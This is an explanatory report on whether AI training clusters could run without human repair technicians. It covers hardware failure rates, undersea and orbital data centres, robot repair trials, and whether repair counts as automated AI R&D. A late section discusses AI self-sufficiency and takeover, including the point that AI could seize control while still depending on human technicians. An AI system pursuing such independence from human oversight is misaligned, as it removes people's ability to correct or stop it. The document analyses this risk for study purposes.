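Data centres often have duplicates of this equipment, but duplication helps much less without repairs. Suppose a hall has two pumps, either of which can cool it alone, and each pump fails once in five years on average. One of them then fails about every two and a half years. If a technician replaces it within a day, the chance that the other fails in the meantime is about 1 in 1,800, so the hall loses both pumps about once in 4,600 years. If nobody replaces it, both pumps will have failed after seven and a half years on average.

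A hall depends on many such pairs. The chance that both halves of a pair fail within *t* years is (1 − e^(−*t*/5))². If the hall needs ten pairs of pumps, power units and other equipment, it has a 28% chance of stopping within a year and an even chance of stopping within 18 months. The ten pairs and five-year lifetime are illustrative, and real equipment may last longer. Whatever the lifetime, a duplicate provides most of its protection only if someone replaces the broken unit quickly.

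Some equipment also needs attention before it fails. Filters clog, coolant needs treatment, and backup generators need fuel and regular tests.

A company in a hurry may not have duplicate equipment. IBM put its later cluster, Blue Vela, in an existing building with about half the power and cooling the cluster needed. Engineers got about 70% more power by bypassing the backup batteries and the main duplicate power supply. IBM planned to restore full backup over nine months, and until then a single power fault could more easily stop the cluster.

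We can compare these faults with node failures by multiplying how often a fault happens by how much capacity it removes and how long that capacity stays out. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, uses this measure for data centres in space. Over a year without repairs, a cluster would lose about 11% of its computing time to node failures at IBM's average rate. A fault that stops the entire hall once in ten years would take away about 5% on average, but the cluster would have about a 90% chance of losing nothing to it and a 10% chance of losing about half the year. A company could reduce the risk of losing everything by spreading the cluster over several halls with separate power and cooling.

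### Microsoft's undersea data centre

Microsoft has tested how well servers run when nobody can reach them. On 1 June 2018, its Project Natick team lowered a steel cylinder holding 864 servers in 12 racks to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, 36 metres down. The cylinder was filled with dry nitrogen instead of air and used 240 kilowatts. Microsoft planned to run it for up to five years without maintenance, but retrieved it after 25 months, on 9 July 2020.

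DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that six of 855 undersea servers broke in just over 25 months, compared with eight of 135 in a control group on land. (Microsoft counts 864 undersea servers.) The failure rates were 0.7% undersea and 5.9% on land, and Microsoft describes the undersea rate as one-eighth of the rate on land. With only 14 failures, the true ratio could plausibly be from one-third to about one twenty-fourth.

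After the retrieval, Microsoft said the team suspected that the servers had lasted longer because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and because nobody was there to bump into components. If such bumps cause many failures, a cluster without technicians would break down somewhat more slowly than its record with technicians suggests. Microsoft planned to take any servers that still failed offline and replace the whole set about every five years.

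However, Natick's servers were much simpler than the ones that train large models. They averaged about 280 watts each, while a server with eight modern GPUs uses roughly 10 kilowatts. Even the control group on land lost only about 3% of its servers a year, compared with 22% at IBM's average rate. Sealing GPU servers in nitrogen might help, but Natick doesn't show by how much.

Natick is more encouraging about power and cooling, which kept the servers running for two years with nobody inside. But it was small, with enough power for about 24 eight-GPU servers. It also had outside support, as a marine contractor helped with maintenance and monitoring, and the Orkney grid supplied the electricity. Microsoft has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, who heads its cloud operations, told DCD that it had worked but that she was not building undersea data centres anywhere.

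### Data centres in orbit

Engineers who plan data centres in space must decide how much spare capacity to launch and how much repair to attempt. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting Google's TPUs on solar-powered satellites that fly close together and communicate by laser. On Earth, technicians replace failed TPUs by hand, which the researchers call "obviously impracticable in space". They say the simplest solution is "redundant provisioning", or launching more chips than the system needs, but they don't calculate how many more.

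To have 100 working servers at the end of a five-year mission, an operator would have to launch about 102 if they failed at the rate of Natick's undersea servers, about 116 at the rate of Natick's control group, and about 336 at IBM's average rate.

Radiation may not add many permanent failures to these. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put TPUs in a proton beam, the memory showed irregularities only after nearly three times the dose expected in five years. One chip survived 20 times the five-year dose. Radiation can also cause silent data corruption. At the rate they measured, each chip would have about nine such errors a year, so a training run on 10,000 chips would have one about every six minutes. The researchers say the effect on training needs further study.

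Turyshev's reference design, developed at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, combines spare capacity with repair. It has ten active 100-kilowatt nodes and one reserve node, each with 20 replaceable computing units. Using assumed component failure rates, Turyshev calculates that the cluster would need about 70 repairs a year for random failures and worn-out parts, in addition to more than 300 planned upgrades. Robots would do this work, using a stock of spare parts sized for deliveries six months apart.

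The reserve node mainly covers the time until a repair. If each of the 70 faults disabled one computing unit and went unrepaired, the reserve would offset the losses for only about three and a half months. Some faults would disable less than a full unit, and others could disable a whole node. Turyshev warns that if designers don't plan for maintenance from the start, operators will either have to throw away whole nodes frequently or find that robots can't reach the parts they need to replace.

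Turyshev's cost model includes people again at larger scales, with occasional emergency visits at tens of megawatts and dedicated staff at several hundred megawatts or more. The paper presents these as sensitivity results, not forecasts.

### Could a software intelligence explosion finish first?

That depends on how long the explosion takes. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how fast AI would progress on constant hardware once it had fully automated AI research. The table gives the estimated probabilities that AI would make several years of progress, measured at the recent pace, in a short period.

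| Amount of progress | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

With the model's median values, software alone produces three years' worth of total AI progress in about seven months. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled in effectiveness every three months and has provided half of all AI progress, so this much progress requires 24 doublings. In the median estimate, full automation makes software progress eight times faster, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. Later doublings get slightly faster for about five months, then slow down as software approaches its limits.

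The initial speed-up matters most for this comparison. Forethought considers values from 2 to 32, and the time needed for three years' worth of progress is inversely proportional to the value chosen. It is 29 months at 2 and less than two months at 32. Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

If nodes keep failing, the same progress takes longer. Suppose that research slows down in proportion to the nodes lost. This is somewhat pessimistic, because in Forethought's model a smaller group of researchers working in parallel is more productive per head. If the progress would take *D* months on an intact cluster and a node lasts *m* months on average, it takes this long on a cluster that nobody repairs:

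−*m* ln(1 − *D*/*m*)

The formula has a solution only if *D* is less than *m*, because a cluster without repairs does only as much computing over its whole life as an intact one does in *m* months. A research programme that needs more than that never finishes. The average life of a node is about four years at IBM's average rate, 19 months at its worst rate, and eight and a half months if every Llama 3 interruption destroys a node.

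| Time on an intact cluster | IBM's average rate | IBM's worst rate | Every Llama 3 interruption destroys a node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 7 months | 8 months | 9 months | 17 months |
| 29 months | 45 months | Never finishes | Never finishes |

If full automation makes software progress at least eight times faster, as in Forethought's median case, the company would probably make three years' worth of progress before node failures did serious harm. At IBM's average rate, about 15% of the nodes would have failed by then. If progress were only twice as fast at first, the company would need repairs, or at least a very low failure rate.

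Power and cooling make the slow case look even worse. In the example with ten duplicated pairs, the hall would have about a 14% chance of stopping within eight months and a 96% chance within 45 months. Longer-lasting equipment would lower both probabilities, but a project that takes years would still be much more exposed to a single failure that stops the whole hall.

The software would also have to cope with a cluster that keeps shrinking. Google's and Meta's methods for training around failed nodes would help, though both companies designed them for machines that eventually return. Huawei's system for running finished models, described in *ReviveMoE*, already allows for a failed chip that never comes back. *ReviveMoE* reports that DeepSeek V3, a model made up partly of specialised sections called experts, could lose one thirty-second of its experts with little loss of accuracy. Many such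 losses would do more damage unless the system reloaded the missing experts onto working chips.

All of this assumes that people outside the data centre keep supplying electricity, so even the fastest case falls well short of self-sufficiency. The nodes would also keep failing after the explosion ended. At IBM's average rate, half would fail within three years, and the more capable AI systems running on them would need people or robots to replace the failed nodes.

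## Can robots do the repairs?

Robots can't yet repair a training cluster by themselves, but several companies are testing them on individual tasks, such as reseating parts and plugging in cables. In the best published measurements, robots get these movements right most of the time, but not often enough to work unsupervised on a rack of expensive machines.

### Meta's trials

In August 2026, WIRED interviewed current and former Meta employees for a report on a robot programme that the company had never announced. Bai's *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarise WIRED's findings.

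| Machine | Task | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Watney robots with two arms each | Cabling | Altoona, Iowa | On trial since June 2025 |
| Kinova Gen3 arm | Turning servers off and on, cutting power | Not reported | On trial |
| ABB robots with four wheels, a scissor lift and an arm | Reseating parts | New Albany, Ohio | On trial |
| Wheeled inventory robot | Reading barcodes, inspecting faults | Several sites | In use |
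| Self-driving tug | Moving heavy racks | Several sites | In use |
| Mechanical "finger" | Pressing a power button at a remote operator's request | Some sites | In use |

The machines already in use do the simplest jobs. The mechanical finger presses the power button of a Mac Mini or similar device, whereas engineers can usually reboot a training cluster's servers over the network. The Watney robots attempt work much closer to a technician's. They are slower than a technician and people still supervise them, but Meta's staff consider the results promising.

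Even the inventory robot needs a lot of help. Its camera is black-and-white, so it can't tell a red warning light from a green one, and a person has to check some of the faults. It also has trouble with corners and with cables in its path. Meta has only a few of these robots, so someone has to open doors and steer them between buildings by remote control. Workers also complain about the time the robots spend recharging. A colour camera would let the robot tell the lights apart, and buying more robots would reduce both the trips between buildings and the delays from recharging.

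The most serious limitation concerns the newest machines. According to Bai, Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots aren't equipped for some operations, such as cabling an Nvidia GB300 system. A single fault in one of these 72-GPU racks can take more computing power out of service than a fault in any other machine. A former employee told WIRED that designers had always built data-centre equipment for human hands, so that any repair would take five minutes, and that redesigning it would take time.

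In WIRED's article, one technician estimated that a robot could take over up to 80% of some people's workload if the trials succeed. The figure has spread widely. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* turned it into a worry that robots could replace 80% of data-centre technicians. The technician's estimate is probably also the source of Information Age's figure that such tasks take up 80% of many workers' days.

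### Nvidia and Foxconn's assembly results

Meta hasn't published success rates for its robots, so the best measure of whether robots are dexterous enough for repairs comes from a factory. Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Hon Hai (Foxconn) have used robots for some of the most delicate steps in assembling GB300 systems. The robots worked on test trays, which Nvidia uses to check its computing systems before shipping them.

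In one task, a robot had to pick up a bus bar (a metal bar that carries power), put it in place and screw it down at 16 points. In another, it had to plug four cabled connectors, two large and two small, into a circuit board with very little room for error. According to World Journal's *Nvidia攜鴻海攻AI 機器人幫大忙 伺服器產線自動化首曝光*, the companies gave the robots 3D-printed fingers that adapt to the part, sensors that measure force, and a vision model that finds small connectors among shiny surfaces.

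The Russian technology site ServerNews gives the results of the companies' own tests:

| Step | Success rate | Target | Time | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the bus bar | over 95% | 99.5% | 160 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Plugging in connectors | 90–95% | not reported | 40 seconds per cable | 72 seconds for all four |

At 40 seconds each, four cables take 160 seconds, more than twice the target. The robots may have to fail up to ten times less often to reach the reliability target for the bus bar. Nvidia says the technology isn't ready for mass use, partly because the robots have trouble coordinating their arms when plugging in connectors.

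These success rates are less reassuring for a job with many connectors. If a robot plugs in each connector correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all 20 connectors right on a 20-connector job is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The last column shows how much a second attempt at each failed connector would help.

| Success per connector | All 20 right first time | All 20 right with one retry each |
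|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99.5% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Retrying a failed plug insertion works only if the robot notices its mistake and hasn't bent a pin. A partly inserted plug may work during a test and lose contact a week later, leaving operators with an intermittent fault to track down.

It is also unclear whether the 90–95% refers to each connector or to a full set of four. If a robot gets a set right 95% of the time, its success rate per connector is about 98.7%, and it has a 77% chance of getting 20 connectors right on the first try.

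Speed matters much less for repairs than for assembly. A factory whose robots take twice as long over each tray needs twice as many robots to maintain its output. But if a robot took four hours over a repair that takes a technician two, the cluster would lose less than 0.015% of its computing time to the extra two hours, even at IBM's worst rate, where 5% of nodes fail each month. The robot could also work overnight, finishing a repair it began at 3 a.m. before a technician arrived at 8 a.m.

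An operator also wouldn't need many robots. At that failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 625 repairs a month. At four hours each, about five robots could do them all, even if each spent a third of its time recharging. The robots would need to be much more reliable than today's, but they could be fairly slow.

### Why repair is harder than assembly

The factory robots had an easier job than a repair robot would. On an assembly line, the part, where it goes and what the tray looks like are all known in advance. Even so, Nvidia needed adaptable robots, because its designs change so quickly and it makes so few test trays that a fixed assembly line wouldn't be worthwhile.

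Repairs vary much more. When a server loses contact with a GPU, the cause might be the GPU, the board that holds it or a poor connection between them, so the technician may have to try several parts. One machine can also have several faults at once, which makes it harder to work out what to replace.

Software can handle part of this problem. *HardwareDx* (2026) describes an AI system that diagnoses faults in large AI data centres and prescribes repairs. It represents each machine as a graph of connected components, so it can apply what it learned from one type of server to another. In tests on working data centres, the system reduced average repair time by up to 18.3%. In separate tests on past data, it became competitive at diagnosing faults on new types of machine up to several months earlier than models that had not been trained on other types. That could help with the newest hardware,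 which Facebook's repair system often misdiagnosed.

The 18.3% reduction in repair time is the best result, not the average, and a five-day repair shortened by that much would still take about four days. But a robot would need this kind of instruction, which names the machine and the part to replace.

The same software could also change the technician's job before robots take it over. Two Meta employees told WIRED that the company is developing AI tools that they believe will let it hire less skilled, cheaper workers. One technician complained that Meta no longer wants people who can make complex diagnoses, only "smart hands" who follow the AI's instructions. If that is right, a company could train replacements faster, which would ease a shortage of technicians even if robots never became able to plug in cables.

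A data-centre rack is also harder for a robot to work in than a factory bench, where it can approach a tray from above with nothing in the way. At the rack, it may have to reach past a bundle of cables and move some without pulling any out. According to Bai, robots in earlier trials elsewhere in the industry sometimes crushed servers while attempting simple operations.

The machines around the faulty one are usually still running, so a robot that dislodged a cable could stop a training run. This might be tolerable if it happened occasionally. The 625 monthly repairs in the example come to about 21 a day. If a robot disturbed a running machine in one repair out of twenty, it would cause about one extra interruption a day, while a cluster of 100,000 GPUs already has about 48 a day at Llama 3's interruption rate.

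A coolant leak would be much worse than a dislodged cable. Before anyone can remove a tray from a liquid-cooled GB300 rack, the tray's coolant connections have to separate and seal. A leak could damage other trays or force the operator to shut down the whole rack. A robot that sometimes knocks out a cable but almost never causes a leak would therefore be more useful than one that does the reverse.

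Microsoft researchers define a self-maintaining system as one in which software can direct robots to maintain and repair hardware automatically. They argue that this would reduce downtime and accidental damage, making it less likely that one repair causes further failures. Microsoft's undersea servers, which nobody could bump into, offer slight support for the claim about damage, but they show only the benefit of keeping people out, not that a robot would do less damage than a person.

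Research on robotic maintenance predates the current trials. In 2023, for instance, *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* presented a design for data-centre maintenance robots that used virtual reality and a digital twin (a software model that mirrors a physical system). Since then, the harder problem has been getting robots to work reliably on real equipment.

### Machines that are easier to repair

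Designers can also change the machine to suit the robot, for example by using blind-mate connectors. These line themselves up as a part slides into place, so nobody has to see or reach the plug. A tutorial at Hot Chips (2025), a chip-industry conference, shows that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks already use them for the cables and coolant pipes at the back. The front of the rack still has a large area for ordinary cables, which may be partly why Meta's robots can't handle it.

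Blind-mate connectors make it practical to replace a whole tray instead of repairing it in the rack. A robot would unplug the front cables, pull out the tray and slide in a spare. Someone could repair the faulty tray on a workbench, away from running machines, in conditions much more like those in Nvidia and Foxconn's tests. The cluster would have a working machine again within minutes or hours, however long the bench repair took.

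The drawback is that the operator must own more trays, because when one GPU in a GB300 tray fails, three good ones go to the workshop too. If bench repairs take five days and the failure rate matches that of Llama 3's training run, about 1% of the trays would be in the workshop at any time. The simpler repair probably justifies the extra trays.

Nvidia's next generation of racks, Vera Rubin, also simplifies the tray. The GB300 tray is full of loose cables, and Fast Company Middle East reports that Nvidia replaced dozens of them with a midplane connector, which joins circuit boards directly. Only two cables remain, one for power and one for the network. A robot with a 95% success rate per connector would have a 29% chance of plugging in 24 cables correctly at the first attempt, and a 90% chance with two cables. These figures don't count the midplane connector.

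Nvidia says its changes to the trays and racks simplify assembly, and there is some evidence that they help with automation. Instrumental, which sells software to manufacturers, describes building AI racks as largely manual work, with more than 30 trays in a rack and hundreds of connectors. By contrast, World Journal reports that a Foxconn subsidiary assembled Vera Rubin racks for Microsoft on a "100% automated" production line, though the phrase may describe only part of the process. Nvidia made these changes at least partly to build racks faster, but a tray that is easier for a robot to assemble should usually be easier for one to repair.

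Operators can also give robots more time and space. Optical switches like Google's can route around faulty machines, so an operator could wait until several machines in one rack had failed, then turn off the power and coolant and send in a robot when no neighbouring machine was running. This would need more spare capacity, but a mistake would do much less harm.

### How much could robots take over?

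Optimists can point to cheaper robots and much better AI models to control them. Several start-ups are developing robots that can assemble servers, replace parts and redo cabling. Microsoft and Google announced investments in data-centre robotics in 2024, and Amazon has described robots that help recycle components. ServerNews reports that Foxconn expects to use humanoid robots to build AI servers in Houston and then extend them to other American plants.

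Paul Golding of the chipmaker Analog Devices told WIRED that more and more customers want humanoid robots to run their data centres without people in the building, because the halls could then be dark and hotter. Less cooling would save energy, but *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* notes that high temperatures can make servers fail more often, so the robots might have more to repair.

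Some of the demand for robots in data centers is for work other than repairs. Fortune (2026) quotes a Boston Dynamics executive on a "huge, huge uptick in interest from data centers", but the company's robot dogs patrol the sites, provide video surveillance and report security threats rather than replace GPUs.

Helen Oleynikova, who heads Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the industry has had many trials and demonstrations but no solution that demonstrably works. Her company is developing prototype robots to replace failed parts and cables, so she has little commercial reason to understate what such robots can do. Nvidia's own results support her, because the robots still fell short of their targets after considerable engineering work on a few known steps.

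Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan told WIRED that the United States has a serious shortage of skilled people to build and run data centres, and Meta plans to train thousands a year in electrical, mechanical and plumbing trades. Meta has a reason to emphasise jobs because it gets local tax breaks, which are worth tens of millions of dollars a year in Altoona. But Brennan's claim could be true even if the robot trials succeed, because none of the robots being tested does the work of an electrician or plumber.

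Even if robots could do only some of the repairs, they could greatly reduce the number of technicians needed. A cluster of a million GPUs might need 30 to 80 technicians for repairs. If robots took over 80% of that work, the operator would need 6 to 16. The remaining repairs would probably include the hardest faults, so those technicians would have to be highly skilled.

With repair robots, a cluster without technicians would also last much longer. If the robots could repair four out of five failed nodes, the cluster would permanently lose nodes at a fifth of the usual rate. Half the nodes would be gone after about 14 years rather than 2.9 years at IBM's average failure rate, and after more than five and a half years rather than 13.5 months at its worst rate. To reach those figures, the cluster would need a steady supply of spare parts, and the power and cooling equipment would have to last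 as long as the servers.

The robots would also need maintenance, which people do at present. Watney Robotics has advertised for a technician with at least two years of electromechanical experience to help keep its robots running around the clock. A site with only two robots and nobody to fix them could lose both long before it ran out of working servers. Turyshev lists "robots that can recover other robots" among the technologies that large data centres in orbit still need.

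## Is cluster repair part of AI research and development?

Published definitions differ on whether a company must automate physical repairs before it can claim full automation of AI research.

Suppose a tray of four GPUs fails while a large model is training. Software moves the run to a spare tray, and an engineer at a desk confirms that the failed one needs replacing. A technician then unplugs its front cables, pulls it out of the rack, slides in an identical tray and reconnects the cables. Is the technician doing AI R&D?

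### Dismissing the technical staff

Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, counts AI R&D as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its "members of technical staff" and its technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% threshold arbitrary. In her predictions for 2026, she gave a 10% chance that a company would meet it by the end of the year.

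"Member of technical staff" is a common job title for researchers and engineers at AI companies, and Cotra also writes of "technical staff working on AI R&D", so the technician probably doesn't count as technical staff in this sense. But her work is technical in the ordinary sense, so someone applying the test might dismiss her too.

That could change the result, depending on how long the test lasts. Suppose AI replaces the researchers perfectly and research slows in proportion to the nodes lost. At IBM's average rate of hardware failures, a cluster without repairs would do about 11% less computing in the first year, so the company would pass. In the second year it would do about 30% less, and the company would fail. At IBM's worst rate, the loss would be about 25% in the first year, right at the limit. These figures leave out power and cooling faults, which could stop the cluster altogether.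 Cotra's definition doesn't specify how long to wait before measuring.

The technician's employer also matters, because the test removes only the company's own staff. A technician who works for a cloud provider keeps her job however broadly we read "technical staff". Two companies with the same AI and the same number of technicians could therefore get different results because one owns its data centres and the other rents them. The same problem affects engineers who work remotely. Five companies shared the work of running the machines and developing the model on the cluster that Lablup studied. A company that contracted out its fault-finding could dismiss all its own staff and still have people debugging its training runs.

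In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra avoids this problem by asking about a whole sector instead of one company. She imagines that nobody at any employer can do any "AI research or engineering work". AI reaches "adequacy" if it can make any progress by itself. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed up progress. Her 25% test describes a point somewhat beyond parity.

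Cotra applies these milestones separately to AI research and to AI production. Production covers chips, factories, power plants and "everything else that goes into producing and running AI systems", so the technician's work counts as production rather than research. Cotra expects adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year. She expects the resulting AI systems to learn the physical skills that production needs, but companies would then still have to build enough robots. On this timetable, AI could do all the research for a while before robots took over replacing trays from people.

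Today, researchers are also much harder to do without in the short term than technicians are. Cotra thinks that if AI agents took over all the researchers' work now, progress would stop within weeks, whereas a cluster without technicians would probably keep running for months.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic has defined automated research using job descriptions, and both versions exclude the technicians who repair clusters. In March 2025, the company split its AI R&D threshold into two levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, set the lower level at AI that could fully automate the work of "an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Technicians don't fit that description because they aren't researchers and have to be on site to replace a tray.

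The current threshold, in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, no longer mentions remote work. One of the two ways a model can cross it is by being able to replace the company's "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The technician has neither job title. Dropping "remote-only" could in principle bring in some physical work, such as a research engineer's occasional visits to a data centre to inspect a machine, but any such work is probably a tiny part of the job.

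The other way to cross the threshold is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic would have to observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without major contributions from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. Automation would also have to be a plausible cause of much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, if AI normally advances ninefold in a year, measured by growth in computing power combined with improvements in algorithms, it would advance about 81-fold in a year at double the rate.

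Whether repair is part of AI R&D makes no difference for this second route. If progress doubled while hundreds of technicians were still replacing trays, Anthropic would treat the threshold as crossed. That makes sense for a safety policy, because Anthropic is concerned that faster AI research could make other dangerous capabilities develop very quickly.

### Lists of research tasks

A technician's work is easier to count as AI research and development under Epoch AI's task list, because the list includes the aim of keeping clusters healthy, which arguably covers replacing a broken tray.

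However, the list describes the work of a leading AI company, and many technicians work for other organisations. The list also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does everything with little or no human involvement. A single rating for detecting and replacing faulty trays would be hard to interpret, because software already does most of the detection and people do nearly all of the replacement. The list is meant to split any task whose parts AI would probably take over at very different times, so detection and replacement should be separate entries, even if both count as AI R&D.

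The list is also provisional. Its authors call it a first attempt and invite corrections, and Epoch AI published it in a newsletter for more opinionated or informal views that don't necessarily reflect the organisation's.

CSET's workshop report supports both answers. It defines AI R&D as work that improves AI capabilities, which replacing a failed tray with an identical one doesn't do. It treats running experiments and training AI systems as the core functions, and groups managing hardware with raising money and managing office space as other things that research depends on. But it also lists "provisioning and managing compute clusters" among the engineering tasks for which benchmarks could track automation. In one of its scenarios, AI R&D isn't fully automated partly because people still operate the data centres.

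CSET's definition also has an odd consequence. It includes manufacturing better hardware if this contributes to improving AI, so a factory worker who assembles a faster type of tray could be doing AI R&D. If the technician replaced the broken tray with one of these faster trays, her work might count too, although she would do almost the same thing as when installing a tray of the original type.

Her work also falls outside all three of Forethought's feedback loops. Being physical does not by itself exclude it, since the software loop can include physical experiments that generate training data. The chip production loop comes closest to repair, because new chips and repaired trays both add to the number of working chips, but it covers making chips, not maintaining them.

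If robots built chips, production could partly replace repair, though people or robots would still have to install the new nodes. At IBM's average failure rate, a company doubling its number of working nodes every year would need about 35% more new nodes if it threw away broken ones instead of repairing them.

### Claims that involve no humans at all

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing ever more advanced AI until the process sustains itself and "no longer requires human intervention". Taken literally, this definition is not met if the process still needs a technician to replace a tray.

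The interviewees probably had research in mind. Field and colleagues report that the last stage they expected was AI systems carrying out complete research cycles independently. An AI system could do that on machines that people repair. Still, a forecast that AI will build its successor "with no human involvement" could mean either that no person did any of the research or that no person touched the cluster.

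Even the stricter reading doesn't necessarily require robots. In a three-month training run at IBM's average failure rate, about 6% of the nodes would fail, well within the 10% that IBM keeps as a buffer. A company could let AI run the project with no one entering the server hall until the model was finished. At IBM's worst rate, about 14% would fail, so the company would need a larger buffer or software that could continue with fewer machines.

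But the model would still depend on the people who built the cluster, made its chips and kept the power station running. If "no human involvement" excluded their work too, the forecast could not come true until robots ran almost the entire supply chain.

In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra defines self-sufficiency as having a set of AI systems and physical infrastructure that could keep making more copies of the AI indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". Her shorter definition, also in Planned Obsolescence, explicitly includes "repairing and maintaining the physical substrate they run on", which covers the work of cluster technicians.

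Repair would be one of the first things such a population needed. Cotra suggests that the AI systems could at first make more copies of themselves on the same hardware by making their software more efficient. Later, they would have to mine materials, manufacture chips and build power stations. But they would need robots to maintain the buildings, the power supply and the chips from the beginning.

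AI systems might not be self-sufficient even if they were capable of doing the technician's job. Suppose robots could replace trays, but the company still employed people because they were cheaper. If those people disappeared, the AI systems might not be able to build and deploy enough robots before the cluster failed. Cotra expects a period when it will be unclear how replaceable the last human workers are. A data centre where robots do four-fifths of the repairs would be a good example.

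Cotra gave self-sufficiency a 2.5% chance by the end of 2026, compared with 10% for full automation of AI R&D. She is interested in self-sufficiency because of the risk of AI takeover. AI systems that killed everyone while they still needed human technicians would eventually destroy themselves. But she also thinks AI could take control of the world while depending on people for important physical work, so the need for technicians is only a limited safeguard.

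The table applies each definition to the technician with the failed tray.

| Definition | Is she inside? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's full automation of AI R&D | Probably not | Her job title and employer |
| Anthropic's 2025 threshold | No | She isn't a researcher and can't work remotely |
| Anthropic's 2026 threshold | No | Her job title, or only the speed of progress |
| Epoch AI's task list | Arguably | Whether keeping clusters healthy includes hands-on work |
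| CSET's definition | Probably not | An identical tray doesn't improve AI |
| Forethought's three loops | No | She improves no software or chip design and makes no chips |
| Field and colleagues' intelligence explosion | Yes, if read literally | Replacing a tray is human intervention |
| Cotra's self-sufficiency | Yes | The definition names repair |

### The case for leaving repair out

If AI R&D means improving AI or finding out how to improve it, cluster repair isn't part of it. A technician who replaces a faulty tray returns the cluster to its earlier state. The repair doesn't make any model more capable, and nobody learns anything about AI from it.

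The best argument against excluding cluster repair from AI research and development is that a strict rule against maintenance would also exclude much of a research engineer's work, which AI companies already treat as part of research. CSET's examples of research engineering include monitoring an experiment to make sure it doesn't crash, and Epoch AI's list includes fixing a troubled training run. Like a technician repairing a cluster, an engineer who restarts a crashed run from a checkpoint restores an earlier state and may learn nothing new.

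A narrower rule would count work as AI research and development only if the worker has to understand the training run. The engineer usually does, because the same symptom can come from the code, the data or the hardware. The technician doesn't, and would replace the tray the same way if the cluster were running weather forecasts. This rule works better, though it might also exclude some software work, such as fixing a storage driver, which may not require any knowledge of the model.

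Another reason to exclude repair is that AI companies also need it to serve customers. An AI company may use the new tray to train a model this month and to answer customers' questions the next, and the technician would do the same job at a business that did no research. Her work therefore looks more like a general cost of owning computers than part of research.

But shared use can't be enough to exclude a task. Epoch AI counts keeping finished models available to users as AI R&D, even though customers benefit directly. If research and training used 60% of the cluster, an accountant could also assign them 60% of the technician's hours. But the accountant could divide the electricity bill in the same way, so this calculation would show how much the research costs without showing that the technician does any of it.

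### The case for counting repair

The simplest argument for counting cluster repair as part of AI research and development is that a company can't keep training models without it. As the locked hall shows, this is true of a research programme lasting several years but not necessarily of a single training run. Even the longer programme can depend on work that isn't research, such as generating electricity.

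A better argument is that finding faults is often part of a researcher's job. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, whose tasks included investigating network and hardware problems and detecting cluster problems during training. One participant said that dealing with problems in large computing clusters took up much of their work, although a typical research paper would never mention it.

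This evidence is thin, because only two of the eight distinguished between organising and monitoring large runs in any detail. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task. But we would expect this if hardware faults matter mainly at large scale. Leading AI companies work at much larger scales than most academic researchers.

Owen's interviews support counting the search for a fault as AI research and development more than they support counting the physical repair. None of the listed tasks involves replacing a part. Owen studied the work of researchers and engineers and deliberately left out related work that isn't directly part of their jobs, such as chip design. It would be strange to exclude designing a better chip but include replacing a chip with an identical one.

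Leaving repair out of the definition of AI research and development also makes it easier for a company to claim full automation, and an outsider might reasonably take that claim to mean that the company no longer needs technicians.

Counting repair as part of AI research and development would hardly change the percentage of work reported as automated, but it could delay a report of full automation by years. If AI did sixty desk tasks without supervision and people did one hands-on task, and each task had equal weight, the company would report 98% automation. The figure would stay at 98% until robots could do the repairs, though AI progress could accelerate long before then.

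Full automation would be a poor warning sign if it had to include robots that repair clusters. Anthropic plans stronger safeguards for its automation threshold, including complete logs of all critical AI development and systematic tests of whether Claude has dangerous tendencies. If the threshold required repair robots, these safeguards might not start until after the acceleration they were meant to address. Companies could better prevent misleading claims about automation by reporting how many technicians their clusters depend on, including those who work for suppliers.

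### Should diagnosis count and hands-on repair not?

The arguments so far support dividing the job. Working out what is wrong with a training run would count as AI R&D, even when the cause is hardware, but unplugging, moving and replacing the parts would not. Owen notes that economists who study automation usually look at tasks instead of whole occupations, so dividing a repair this way is not unusual.

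A corrupted gradient is a good test case for whether cluster repair is part of AI research and development. The gradient is the set of numbers the training software uses to update the model at each step. Silent data corruption in a single chip can spoil it, as happened in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, when 32 parameters suddenly became enormous.

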